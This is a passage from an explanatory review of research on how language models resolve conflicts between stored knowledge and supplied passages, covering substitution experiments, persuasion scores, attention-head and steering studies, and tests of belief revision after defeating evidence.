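1. Give the model the question with a genuine passage, which reports that the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. Keep the question only if the model answers "Germany".
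2. Replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" wherever it appears in the passage, and leave the rest alone.
3. Ask the question again with the altered passage.
4. Record whether the model answers "Germany", "Taiwan" or something else.

In this case the model still answered "Germany". It had learned the original answer in training, so the researchers took this as a sign that it was relying on its weights instead of the passage. Many later studies first ask the question without a passage, which tests more directly what the model has stored.

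The usual summary of the results is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model gives the original answer to 30 questions out of 100, the substituted answer to 50 and some third answer to 20, its ratio is 30/80, or 37.5 per cent. The ratio ignores the other 20 answers, which can be a large omission because the altered passages often led Longpre's models to a third answer.

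### Why early and later studies disagreed

Longpre and colleagues found that models often ignored the passage. When they trained T5, a Google language model, on questions people had typed into a search engine, it rarely gave the substituted answer in more than half of cases, and it went back to the original answer in up to 20 per cent. When they trained it on questions about news stories instead, it went back to the original answer in up to 75 per cent of cases. The memorisation ratio also rose with model size.

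Two years later, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got both this result and nearly its opposite from the same eight models, which included ChatGPT and GPT-4. When they swapped one name for another, as Longpre had done, the models tended to keep their stored answers. They also had ChatGPT write whole new passages supporting the false answers. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and a government website. The models usually accepted these passages when they had nothing else to read.

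Most of the difference comes from how the researchers built the passages. One of the swapped passages named London as the capital of the USA and then mentioned the Washington Monument. A careful reader would suspect a mistake, because the rest of the text still supports the original answer. Such a passage has a low likelihood ratio in the earlier formula, so a model that keeps its answer may be making full use of the evidence. Coherence has the same effect on newer models. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models and found that every one was more likely to give the answer in the context after a fluent passage of about 120 tokens than after a bare statement.

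Xie and colleagues also mixed passages that supported the stored answer with passages that opposed it. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the memorisation ratios were:

| Passages for and against the stored answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% |
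| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% |

They describe the models' preference for supporting passages as confirmation bias. But one passage on each side should roughly cancel out, so a model that reasoned perfectly would keep whichever answer it had preferred before reading anything. A ratio of 65 per cent is therefore not too high. The rise from the third row to the fourth is harder to defend, since balanced evidence should cancel however much of it there is. The effect of order is also harder to defend. With one passage on each side, Llama 2 7B kept its stored answer 33 per cent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 per cent when it came last.

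The table also allows a rough comparison of the two factors. GPT-4 keeps its answer more often than ChatGPT in every row, which could mean that it starts with higher prior odds or that it makes less use of evidence. If only the prior odds differed, the ratio of GPT-4's odds of keeping an answer to ChatGPT's would be the same in every row. The ratio is close to 2.5 in the first three rows, and 1.8 and 1.6 in the last two. This looks more like a difference in prior odds than in how the models respond to evidence, but the comparison is only suggestive, because the figures are shares of questions answered, not levels of confidence in a single claim, and the two models did not get identical sets of questions.

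### Measuring persuasion

Counting changed answers misses any shift too small to change the answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measured how far a passage moves all of a model's answer probabilities. Their persuasion score for a context *c* and a question *q* is:

persuasion = Σ P(*a* | *c*, *q*) × log [P(*a* | *c*, *q*) / P(*a* | *q*)]

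The sum runs over every possible answer *a*. P(*a* | *q*) is the probability of that answer without the context, and P(*a* | *c*, *q*) is its probability with it. The score is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A score of zero means the context did not change the probabilities. Du and colleagues call the average score over many contexts the susceptibility of a question. It measures how easily contexts in general can shift the model's answer.

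A low persuasion score can come from either factor. The two imaginary models from earlier both ended up 83 per cent confident after one report of Maduro's capture. Model A had come down from 99 per cent and scores 0.33 nats. Model B, the one with the second factor, had come down from 90 per cent and scores only 0.02. But a third model without the second factor, which makes full use of the report but starts at odds of 9,999 to 1, would score even lower, at 0.004.

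The score also rises when a passage strengthens the model's original answer, so it doesn't show which way the model moved. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by choosing a target answer and measuring how much closer the context brings the model to it. In the simplest version, the result is the rise in the target's probability, which would be 0.16 for model A and 0.07 for model B. More elaborate versions give partial credit for near misses, so moving a film rating from one star to four counts as progress towards a target of five. This is a better measure of how far a model moved, but neither score shows why it moved so little.

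### What predicts resistance

Familiarity is one predictor of whether a claim yields to the context. Du and colleagues compared real names with invented ones in Pythia, a family of small open models. In the version with 6.9 billion weights, contexts shifted answers about real names significantly less than answers about invented ones for 73 of 122 kinds of open question. Answers also tended to shift less when the name and answer appeared together more often in the training data, though the correlation was weak. This fits the first factor well, since repetition in training raises the prior odds.

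Surprisingly, the models tested in *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) were swayed most by altered passages about facts that never change and least by those about facts that change often. The researchers estimated each fact's changeability by counting how many times editors had altered it in Wikidata, a public database. They then replaced the answers in Wikipedia passages with similar ones and showed the passages to three models with about 7 billion weights each. Augenstein (2026), one of the researchers, says in the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that changeability is the strongest and most consistent sign that a context will fail to persuade a model, ahead of popularity.

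A careful reader would do the reverse, revising a claim about who holds an office much more readily than one about where someone was born. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that training text contains several answers to a question whose answer changes over time, so a new answer has to displace all of them. But if a model divides its confidence among several answers, each has a lower probability, so the leading one should be easier to displace.

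Part of the result may come from the measure. On Du's persuasion score, a model whose confidence in a new answer rises from 1 to 99 per cent scores 4.5 nats, while one that rises from 50 to 99 per cent scores 0.6. Marjanović and colleagues used a similar but more elaborate score, which could favour stable facts for the same reason. Wikidata edits are also only a rough guide to how often facts change, because editors correct mistakes as well as record changes. If the finding holds up in larger models, the claims most likely to go out of date would be the hardest to correct with a document.

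The task the user gives the model also matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts constant and varied the task. They used passages that agreed with a model's stored answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, one model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder. The plausible contradiction attributed them to Mars's gravity, and the absurd one to a dance party.

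Contradictions made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence. When asked to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 was about 31 percentage points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When asked to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it got 89.2 per cent right with an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with an absurd one and 33.7 per cent with a plausible contradiction.

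GPT-5.2 therefore made too little use of the passage when told to rely on it and too much when told to ignore it. No single value of *a* describes both failures, because raising it would improve the answers from the passage but worsen those from memory. The problem seems to be at least partly in choosing between the sources as instructed, which neither factor covers. Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage could increase a model's reliance on it as much as adding an explanation did, although a second copy adds no evidence.

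The wording of a claim has a similar influence. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested 16 open models on 3,462 false claims, each worded in 19 ways. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were unusually persuasive, as were formal language, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and sentences addressed to a small child. Reports of what someone's brother believes, hedged claims and questions were less persuasive.

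Some of these differences are reasonable. An encyclopaedia is better evidence than somebody's brother, and "might be" commits the speaker to less than "is". Other wordings test something besides belief. A model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" is doing what the user asked, and a sentence about what would follow if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany doesn't assert that London is the capital of France. Baby talk adds no evidence, so models are clearly wrong to be persuaded by it. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally accepted fewer of the false claims, although the instruction-trained version of one Qwen model accepted more.

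*Memory vs. Context?* shows that such results can vary widely between models. Fouilhé and colleagues mostly used a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Larger models generally kept the stored answer more often. Familiarity mattered in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3 32B. Later stages of training lowered the share of stored answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained versions of Ministral 3.

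Changes that should not matter had even larger effects. Asking for the capital in a question-and-answer format, or with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed the share of stored answers by as much as 95 percentage points in a single model. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, a paragraph about plant cells placed between the false statement and the question raised acceptance of the statement from 29 to 93 per cent. The same paragraph lowered acceptance in some other model families.

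This is a problem for the prediction that a model with the second factor will underuse evidence across unrelated claims. If an irrelevant paragraph can make a model accept evidence it had resisted, a study with a single template can't establish a general fault in how the model uses evidence, or even that the model has a belief, since a belief has to hold across different wordings.

Debatable opinions behave somewhat differently from facts. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) gave nine leading models human-written arguments on 107 contested issues, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. The models changed their stance on many of them. On some issues, though, even one-sided arguments had no effect, and four of the models sometimes moved away from the side being argued. Llama 3.1 8B moved 12.2 per cent towards supporting a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against one.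 In the formula, a fault in using evidence can reduce a shift to nothing but can't reverse it, so the reversals need another explanation.

### How large is the effect in recent models?

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) looked for resistance in an ordinary task, turning database entries into sentences. They took 1,023 sets of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. For most of these they made a false version, by swapping names, dates and places, and a fictional version with invented names. Nine open models then described each set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a small Slavic language spoken in Germany. If disbelief causes mistakes, the sentences should be less faithful to the false entries than to the true ones.

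When another language model, Kimi K3, graded the sentences for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, the average fell only slightly, from 4.49 for true entries to 4.44 for false ones. Telling the models to treat every entry as authoritative made almost no difference. But when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same sentences, the drop was 0.177, between three and four times as large. A team using only DeepSeek as the grader might have reported clear evidence that models resist claims they don't believe.

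Kimi is the more reliable grader. On 108 sentences the researchers had set aside for checking, it gave exactly the same score as a human 71 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for DeepSeek. But it was more generous than the human graders, by 0.35 points when the entry was true and by 0.16 when it was false. The 0.19-point difference between the two is nearly four times the drop measured with Kimi, so the whole effect could have come from the grader. Sun and colleagues noticed a similar problem when GPT-4o marked a correct summary of a passage wrong because the passage gave dangerous advice about toothache.

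The result doesn't mean that resistance has disappeared. Kochelka and colleagues chose local facts because models have less information about them, and the best model correctly sorted entries as true, false or fictional only 54 per cent of the time. Where a model has no stored claim, the entry has nothing to conflict with. The task is also close to copying, for which Sun and colleagues had found little effect. A few outputs did override the data. When an entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

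Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, chose questions to which the models already had a stored answer. Each of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered all 86 questions, on health, psychology and economics, correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the models an encyclopaedia-style article that supported a plausible wrong answer. The models usually adopted the wrong answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. The GPT and Claude models kept the right answer most often. The models did much better on FaithEval, an older set of passages that contradict common sense.

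These studies suggest that one well-written and plausible passage is usually enough to change a recent model's answer, even when the answer was right. If so, models more often fail by accepting too much than by resisting too much, and they strongly resist mainly claims that seem absurd. But true claims can also seem absurd, as the capture of Maduro, a sitting president, by foreign troops would have to anyone whose knowledge stopped in 2024.

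### True passages against false memories

Nearly all of these experiments give the model a false passage that contradicts a true claim it has stored. A model that keeps answering "Germany" after reading about a war with Taiwan has disobeyed an instruction to follow the passage, but it does not hold an evidence-resistant false belief, because its answer is true. Du, Kümpel and colleagues acknowledge that all the assertions they used are false and so can't represent how models should treat true ones.

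Experiments with false passages still give some evidence of how models treat true ones. A model can't check a document against the world, and an invented report that a company has a new chief executive may look exactly like a real one. A model that rejects the invented report for no good reason would probably reject the real one too. But real reports usually agree with much else that the model has stored, while invented ones often conflict with it somewhere, so these experiments probably overstate how often models reject true passages. Tests with documents retrieved by a search system support this. According to Augenstein, conflicts with stored knowledge were rare in those documents, and made-up test passages had exaggerated how often models reject the context.

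Xie and colleagues also included the reverse case, where a model's remembered answer was wrong. GPT-4 had got 48.7 per cent of the PopQA questions wrong from memory. In one example, a model remembered Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage correctly named Otto Preminger. The main figures combine true and false memories, but GPT-4 kept only 8.9 per cent of its answers when two passages opposed them. If about half of its stored answers were false, it kept at most roughly 18 per cent of the false ones, even if every answer it kept was wrong, so it did not usually resist correction.

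Sun and colleagues describe two other studies from 2024 that bear more directly on the reverse case. Jin and colleagues found that stronger models could be more confident in their own wrong memories than in the external text. Kortukov and colleagues found that models given real documents corrected themselves more reliably than in the artificial tests. In the retrieval experiment by Xu and colleagues, most of Llama's confident errors also disappeared.

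The models Kortukov tested were more likely to keep an old, wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing. This matters for outdated claims because news of a change nearly always mentions what came before. For example, a report of Zohran Mamdani's inauguration will probably name Eric Adams as the outgoing mayor. Researchers could test this by giving a model two versions of the same report, one with the old mayor's name and one without. If the model corrected itself only when the name was missing, neither strong prior odds nor distrust of the source would explain the resistance.

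## How memory and context compete inside the network

Researchers often can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it kept a stored claim because the prior odds were high or because it used the evidence poorly. They have therefore looked inside open models, whose weights anyone can download, to find where the answers from memory and from context arise and what determines which one the model gives.

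### The running sum

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and two kinds of component in each layer add to them. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a layer usually has a dozen or more of them side by side. A feed-forward layer works on one token at a time and holds much of what the model learned in training. (The editing method ROME changes the weights of a feed-forward layer.)

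Each layer adds to a token's list and doesn't replace it, so the list is a running sum:

*x*ₗ = *x*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *x*ₗ is the list after layer *l*, *a*ₗ is what that layer's attention heads add, and *m*ₗ is what its feed-forward layer adds. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's list by a fixed table of weights to give every possible next token a score. The difference between two tokens' scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

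Apart from a rescaling step, contributions to the log odds add up, just as prior odds and evidence do in the logarithmic form of Bayes' theorem. Model A, from the earlier example, held a false claim at 99 to 1 and read a report with a likelihood ratio of 20. If its stored knowledge puts the false answer's score 4.6 above the true one's and the report adds 3.0 to the true answer's score, the false answer still leads by 1.6, which gives odds of about 5 to 1, as before. A network could handle this case correctly without any component that evaluates evidence, as long as the report's contribution was the right size. But the right size depends on how good the report is, so something in the network has to adjust the contribution accordingly.

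### One conflicting question, step by step

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" Their main model was GPT-2 XL, from 2019, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. They switched off parts of the network, a few layers at a time, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. The results suggest this sequence:

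1. Early feed-forward layers add information about each word, so the numbers for "France" come to include facts about France.
2. Attention heads carry the question to the last token, first what it asks for (a capital) and then what it asks about (France).
3. In the later layers, some heads draw "Paris" from the word "France", while others copy "Rome" from the opening statement.
4. Both contributions enter the sum at the last token, and the model gives the answer with the higher score.

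When the model was answering from memory, cutting the link from the last token to "Rome" in the false statement made "Paris" more probable, but cutting the link to "France" made it less probable. The false statement had helped the model recall the true answer because it mentioned France.

A model recalls a fact by adding up several contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified some attention heads that respond to the subject of a question and others that respond to the relation being queried. When the model is asked for the capital of France, the first kind would raise the scores of many things connected with France and the second would raise the scores of many capitals, so both would raise the score of Paris.

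The late timing also holds in newer models. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the running sum into word scores after every layer in their 31 models. In every model family, the stored answer and the context's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

A model can neglect the context for at least two reasons. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the neglect partly to copying heads that attend less to the passage as the answer goes on, and partly to feed-forward layers that add too much stored knowledge. A user would see the same wrong answer in both cases.

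### Memory heads and context heads

The idea that particular heads serve memory or context comes from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They gave Pythia 1.4B, which has 384 heads, statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They calculated how much more each head added to the score of "Warsaw" than to that of "London". They chose a "memory head" that consistently favoured the city the model had memorised, and an "in-context head" that favoured the city in the prompt.

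They then multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, which reversed its contribution. Across 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent, and the share of stored answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent. Amplifying the memory head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of stored answers only to 50 per cent.

The head seems to supply place names rather than favour memory over context in general. Yu and colleagues found that the words it promoted most strongly were mostly geographical. When they applied the same change to a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product, both stored answers and answers from the prompt became less common.

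Jin and colleagues removed groups of attention heads instead of rescaling one. They measured each head's importance by running the model on a normal prompt and on a copy with a key word missing, then replacing the head's output in the normal run with its output from the other run. To favour one kind of answer, they set the outputs of the heads that most hindered it to zero. On world capitals, removing the heads that hindered stored answers raised the average share of such answers across eight models from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent. Removing the heads that hindered answers from the context raised the share of those answers from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent.

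Removing heads chosen using facts about capitals also made models give stored answers more often for other facts, though less reliably. The share of stored answers about official languages rose from 18.8 to 73.7 per cent in Llama 2 7B, but in a test about countries it rose only from 37.2 to 50.9 per cent in GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues acknowledged that the heads might have other functions, and left for later work the question of how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

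### Heads whose role depends on the passage

If memory heads and context heads had fixed roles, a head should keep its role when the passage changes. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested this with six sets of facts: world capitals, athletes' sports, book authors, official languages, company founders and company headquarters. Each question came in three versions: one with no conflict, one with a single false sentence, and one with a fluent paragraph built around a false answer.

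Working mainly with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, they found the four heads whose removal did most to raise the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained one false sentence. They then removed the same heads when the prompt contained a paragraph:

| Head removed | Change in the false answer's probability, one sentence | Change, fluent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
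| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With one sentence, all four heads suppressed the false answer, which makes them memory heads in the earlier terminology. Li and colleagues call them context heads, apparently because removing them promotes the context. With a paragraph, the last two heads supported the false answer. A head's effect depends on what earlier layers have already added to the sum.

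For the same reason, changes that help individually can partly cancel out when combined. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14.

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to avoid both problems. It uses four example questions to select heads that have the desired effect, or at least do no harm, in every version of the conflict. The model runs once to record those heads' outputs, then runs again with scaled copies of the recorded outputs added in. The recordings come from an undisturbed run, so a change in one layer doesn't alter the next correction. These are Gemma's average scores for giving the true stored answer:

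| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Fluent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Removing heads, as Jin and colleagues did | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The last column is the most relevant to the two-factor account. The paragraph had almost eliminated the true answer from the model's replies, but an intervention that added no information restored it to nearly its original level. The context had therefore outweighed the stored claim without erasing it. A correct document presumably overrides a false stored claim in the same way, which would explain why the false claim can return in the next conversation.

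Researchers have not settled how far memory and context share components. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which largely distinct attention circuits carried stored and contextual knowledge. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) gives contrary evidence, at least for text that models have memorised word for word. Pruning different sets of heads reduced recitation of such text by 44 to 94 per cent, which suggests that this kind of memory is spread widely across the heads.

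Even a shared component doesn't make the two factors a single fault. Li and colleagues analysed a network with only two layers and one head in each. It has two tasks, recalling facts and repeating whatever followed a word earlier in the text. They showed that ordinary training can lead the second head to do both jobs. When the tasks conflict, the network gives the recalled answer if

e^(*C*₂) × *C*₄ > e^(*C*₁) × *C*₃

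and otherwise copies from the context. *C*₂ and *C*₁ set how strongly the head attends to the subject of the fact and to the word it could copy. *C*₄ and *C*₃ set how strongly it then promotes each answer. One head does both jobs, but these strengths can differ independently, so recall could be too strong while copying was normal, or the reverse. However, nothing in the formula represents whether the text is believable. This network has two sources and no evaluator.

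### A single direction for reliance on the context

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, reasoned that a model must retrieve its stored answer, retrieve the context's answer and decide which to give. To find where the decision happens, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. Each prompt contained this instruction, a false statement as context, and a question. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity between prompts that differed only in the instruction.

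Moving the attention output of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the context's answer did not become probable until after layer 24, so the choice of source seems to come before the network retrieves that answer. At layer 16, the team found a single direction in the network's activity that carried the choice, much like the direction for verb tense in the study of the current year. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length one, the intervention is:

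*x*_new = *x* − (*u*ᵀ*x*)*u* + *cu*

This replaces the network's value along *u* with a chosen value *c*, which was 6 for the context and −6 for memory. With no instruction in the prompt, the trained model then gave the right answer in both settings for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent with written instructions. The same direction worked for 73 per cent of questions in the standard chat version of Llama, which had never been trained on the task. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

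A mechanism that chooses between memory and context, and is separate from both, is closer to the second factor than any memory head is. But the prompts in each pair contained the same evidence, so the direction encodes an instruction to use the context, which is different from a judgement that the context is right.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction without using instructions, by averaging the difference between a model's activity on a question alone and its activity when a false passage came first. Steering four models of 7 to 9 billion weights along this direction could shift their answers towards stored knowledge or towards the passage, though by very different amounts. The share of stored answers rose from 32.8 to 80.9 per cent in Gemma 2 9B but only from 46.5 to 54.6 per cent in Qwen3 8B. Directions learned from these simple conflicts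 also increased the use of retrieved documents, and in Llama raised the score on one test with deliberately false documents from 62 to 82 per cent. Gains in following instructions were mostly very small. Four larger models mostly showed the same trend.

The direction may partly reflect the presence of a passage rather than a conflict, since only one prompt in each pair had a passage. Lou and colleagues tested this by building directions from passages that agreed with the stored answer or were irrelevant to it. All the directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. On one dataset, steering towards memory raised the share of stored answers from 46.2 to 73.5 per cent with the conflict direction and to 62.1 per cent with the irrelevant-passage direction. So more than half of the effect didn't depend on the passage contradicting the stored answer.

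Their results also allow a rough test of which factor the steering changes. As they strengthened the context from its lowest to its highest level, the share of stored answers in Llama fell from 33.7 to 17.1 per cent. When they steered the model towards memory, the share fell from 56.8 to 47.9 per cent over the same range. In log odds, the second fall is less than half the size of the first. The two would have been about equal if steering had only raised the prior odds. Steering therefore seems to have weakened the response to evidence as well, which would make it a crude way to produce the second factor deliberately. The figures are again shares of questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

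There is much less evidence from models that reason at length before answering. Fouilhé and colleagues included reasoning versions of Ministral 3 but limited every model to ten tokens, too few for real reasoning. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe to detect conflicts token by token during long reasoning. Such a probe could show when a conflict arises, but not what determines how it is resolved.

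### Looking for an evaluator

Separate heads for memory and context would be separate sources of information. A deaf man with Capgras delusion would be unmoved by what his friends told him, but his deafness would not be the second factor. Similarly, a model with weak copying heads would keep its stored answers whether the documents were good or bad. Its measured value of *a* would be low, even though no part of the model had evaluated the documents and rejected them.

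Some results suggest more than copying. Fouilhé and colleagues changed their false statements to say, for example, that the capital of Poland is *not* London. A head that only copied the city would still promote London. The change made little difference to a Pythia model with 160 million weights, but in one with 12 billion it reduced the preference for the named city by 42 percentage points. The larger model evidently took the negation into account. But when the original false statement appeared twice, Pythia models of every size preferred the false answer 85 to 97 per cent of the time, as simple addition would predict.

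A late reversal inside the network could also suggest an evaluator, but a large contribution from memory in the later layers would produce the same pattern without one. *CoRect* (2026) describes errors in which the correct answer scores highly in the middle layers and then drops before the end. In more than 56 per cent of the errors it examined, the correct answer was present internally but was overridden.

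Better evidence for an evaluator would be an internal signal that met four conditions:

- It changes with the quality of the evidence when the claim stays the same.
- Altering it changes the model's answer.
- It works across unrelated subjects.
- Altering it leaves the model's answers unchanged when there are no documents.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, came closest to this test. They kept a false claim fixed and varied its stated authority. They told the model in one prompt that the grass was definitely purple, and in another that this was an unverified rumour. To find the direction that separated high from low authority, they used only prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction could not simply represent a conflict between context and memory. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding this direction to the rumour prompts raised the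 share of answers that followed the context from 14 to 76 per cent.

Strong steering can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. The team therefore also took pairs of matching prompts and swapped their naturally occurring values along the direction, at eight layers. They report that this closed 68 per cent of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen, 56 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in OLMo. But this measure adds the effect on the high-authority prompt to the effect on the low-authority prompt, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200 per cent. On average, each swap moved Qwen 34 per cent of the way, Llama 28 per cent and OLMo 15 per cent. Random directions had almost no effect, so the signal does influence the answer, but most of the effect of authority must reach the answer in other ways.

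The signal did not carry over well to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, directions learned from those questions scored 57 per cent on the same scale, but directions learned from colours scored 9 per cent. In another test, a direction learned from facts about states distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in prompts about countries, yet swapping values along it hardly changed the answers. Shih and colleagues swapped only one layer at a time in that test, so they could have missed a weak effect spread over many layers.

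Authority is also only part of what makes evidence good, since a forgery can sound authoritative. The signal therefore meets the first condition in part and the second within a single task, but largely fails the third. Lou and colleagues tested the fourth condition for their own direction, using questions with no conflicting passage, all of which the models had previously answered correctly. Steering reduced accuracy to between 81 and 98 per cent, depending on the dataset and the direction, so it also disturbed ordinary recall.

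The clearest sign that a language model can develop a separate checking process comes from arithmetic. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found that, in several models, the circuits that calculate a result are structurally separate from those that detect an error in it. Nobody built that division into the models, so training alone can produce it. No one appears to have found a comparable circuit that checks a stored claim against a document.

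## Recognising evidence without revising the answer

If a language model judged evidence in one process and chose its answer in another, it could recognise that a new fact counts against a claim and still repeat the claim. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, looked for this pattern by asking models after each new fact whether a conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened the case for it.

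### Two questions after each new fact

The conversations concern invented things, so a model can't answer from memory. One might state that the zibber is a tool, that tools are generally made of titanium and that titanium objects are generally heavy, and then ask whether the zibber is heavy. On these facts the answer is yes. More facts follow one at a time. Some confirm a step in the chain, some are irrelevant, and some defeat the conclusion, for example by making the zibber an exception to the rule about tools. After each new fact, the model says whether the zibber is heavy ("yes", "no" or "unknown") and how the fact affects that conclusion ("strengthen", "weaken" or "no effect"), without explanation. A program that traces the rules supplies the correct answers.

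Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Their main measure, the bias gap, is a model's accuracy after confirming facts minus its accuracy after defeating facts, counting only turns where the model has just answered "yes". GPT-5.1 was right 97.0 per cent of the time after a confirming fact and 3.5 per cent after a defeating one, a gap of 0.935.

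| Model | Right after a confirming fact | Right after a defeating fact | Calls a defeating fact weakening | Calls a harmless negative fact weakening | Ends on its first answer when it should have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 12.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 7.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 83.9% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.6% | 48.3% |
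| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 34.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 20.4% | 4.7% |

Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, but a model could also produce it simply by repeating its earlier answer. The right answer after a confirming fact is still "yes", so such a model would score 100 per cent on those facts and zero on the others.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) reports an asymmetry that is harder to explain this way, because added support was also meant to change the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was right every time a supporting premise was added but wrong every time a premise was removed or a contrary fact was added. The test had only 30 cases, so it shows that the pattern can occur but not how common it is.

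GPT-5-mini's results are the most striking. It correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of defeating facts as weakening, but its answer to the first question was right for only 20.3 per cent of them. It must therefore have paired the right label with the wrong answer for at least 75 per cent of these facts.

### Did the models recognise the evidence?

A model can label a fact "weakening" just because it is worded negatively. The fifth column of the table gives results from a test for this, which used negative facts that arrived after the conclusion had already failed and so changed nothing. Llama 3.1 70B called 83.9 per cent of these facts weakening, almost the same share as for facts that did defeat the conclusion. Qwen3-32B, when it answered without reasoning, also called the two kinds of fact weakening at almost equal rates. Neither model shows much sign of having recognised the evidence. GPT-5-mini,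 GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did distinguish the two kinds of fact.

The order of the questions also matters. In the standard version the model gives its answer first and its label second, and a model that has changed its answer to "no" can easily label the fact as weakening the case. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for six models. Gemma 4 31B's correct labels fell from 97.0 to 26.4 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 80.3 to 41.4 per cent. The bias gap, however, hardly changed for Gemma 4 31B and rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B. A mid-sized Gemma model that had shown no gap in the standard order now showed one of 0.26.

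Gemma 4 31B therefore seems to have done the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Its small gap suggests that it revised most of its answers correctly, although it mislabelled most of the facts that should have prompted the revisions. Its revisions didn't depend on first naming the effect of the evidence.

The researchers did not reverse the questions for GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.1. Simply repeating "yes" would be unlikely to lead GPT-5-mini to add "weakening", so its labels look more like real recognition, though this argument depends on what its wrong answers were.

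### Can a claim be weakened and still hold?

Outside this test, a model can often answer both "weakened" and "still yes" without contradiction. After one news report, the imaginary model A's confidence that Maduro governed Venezuela fell from 99 to 83 per cent, but "yes" was still its best answer.

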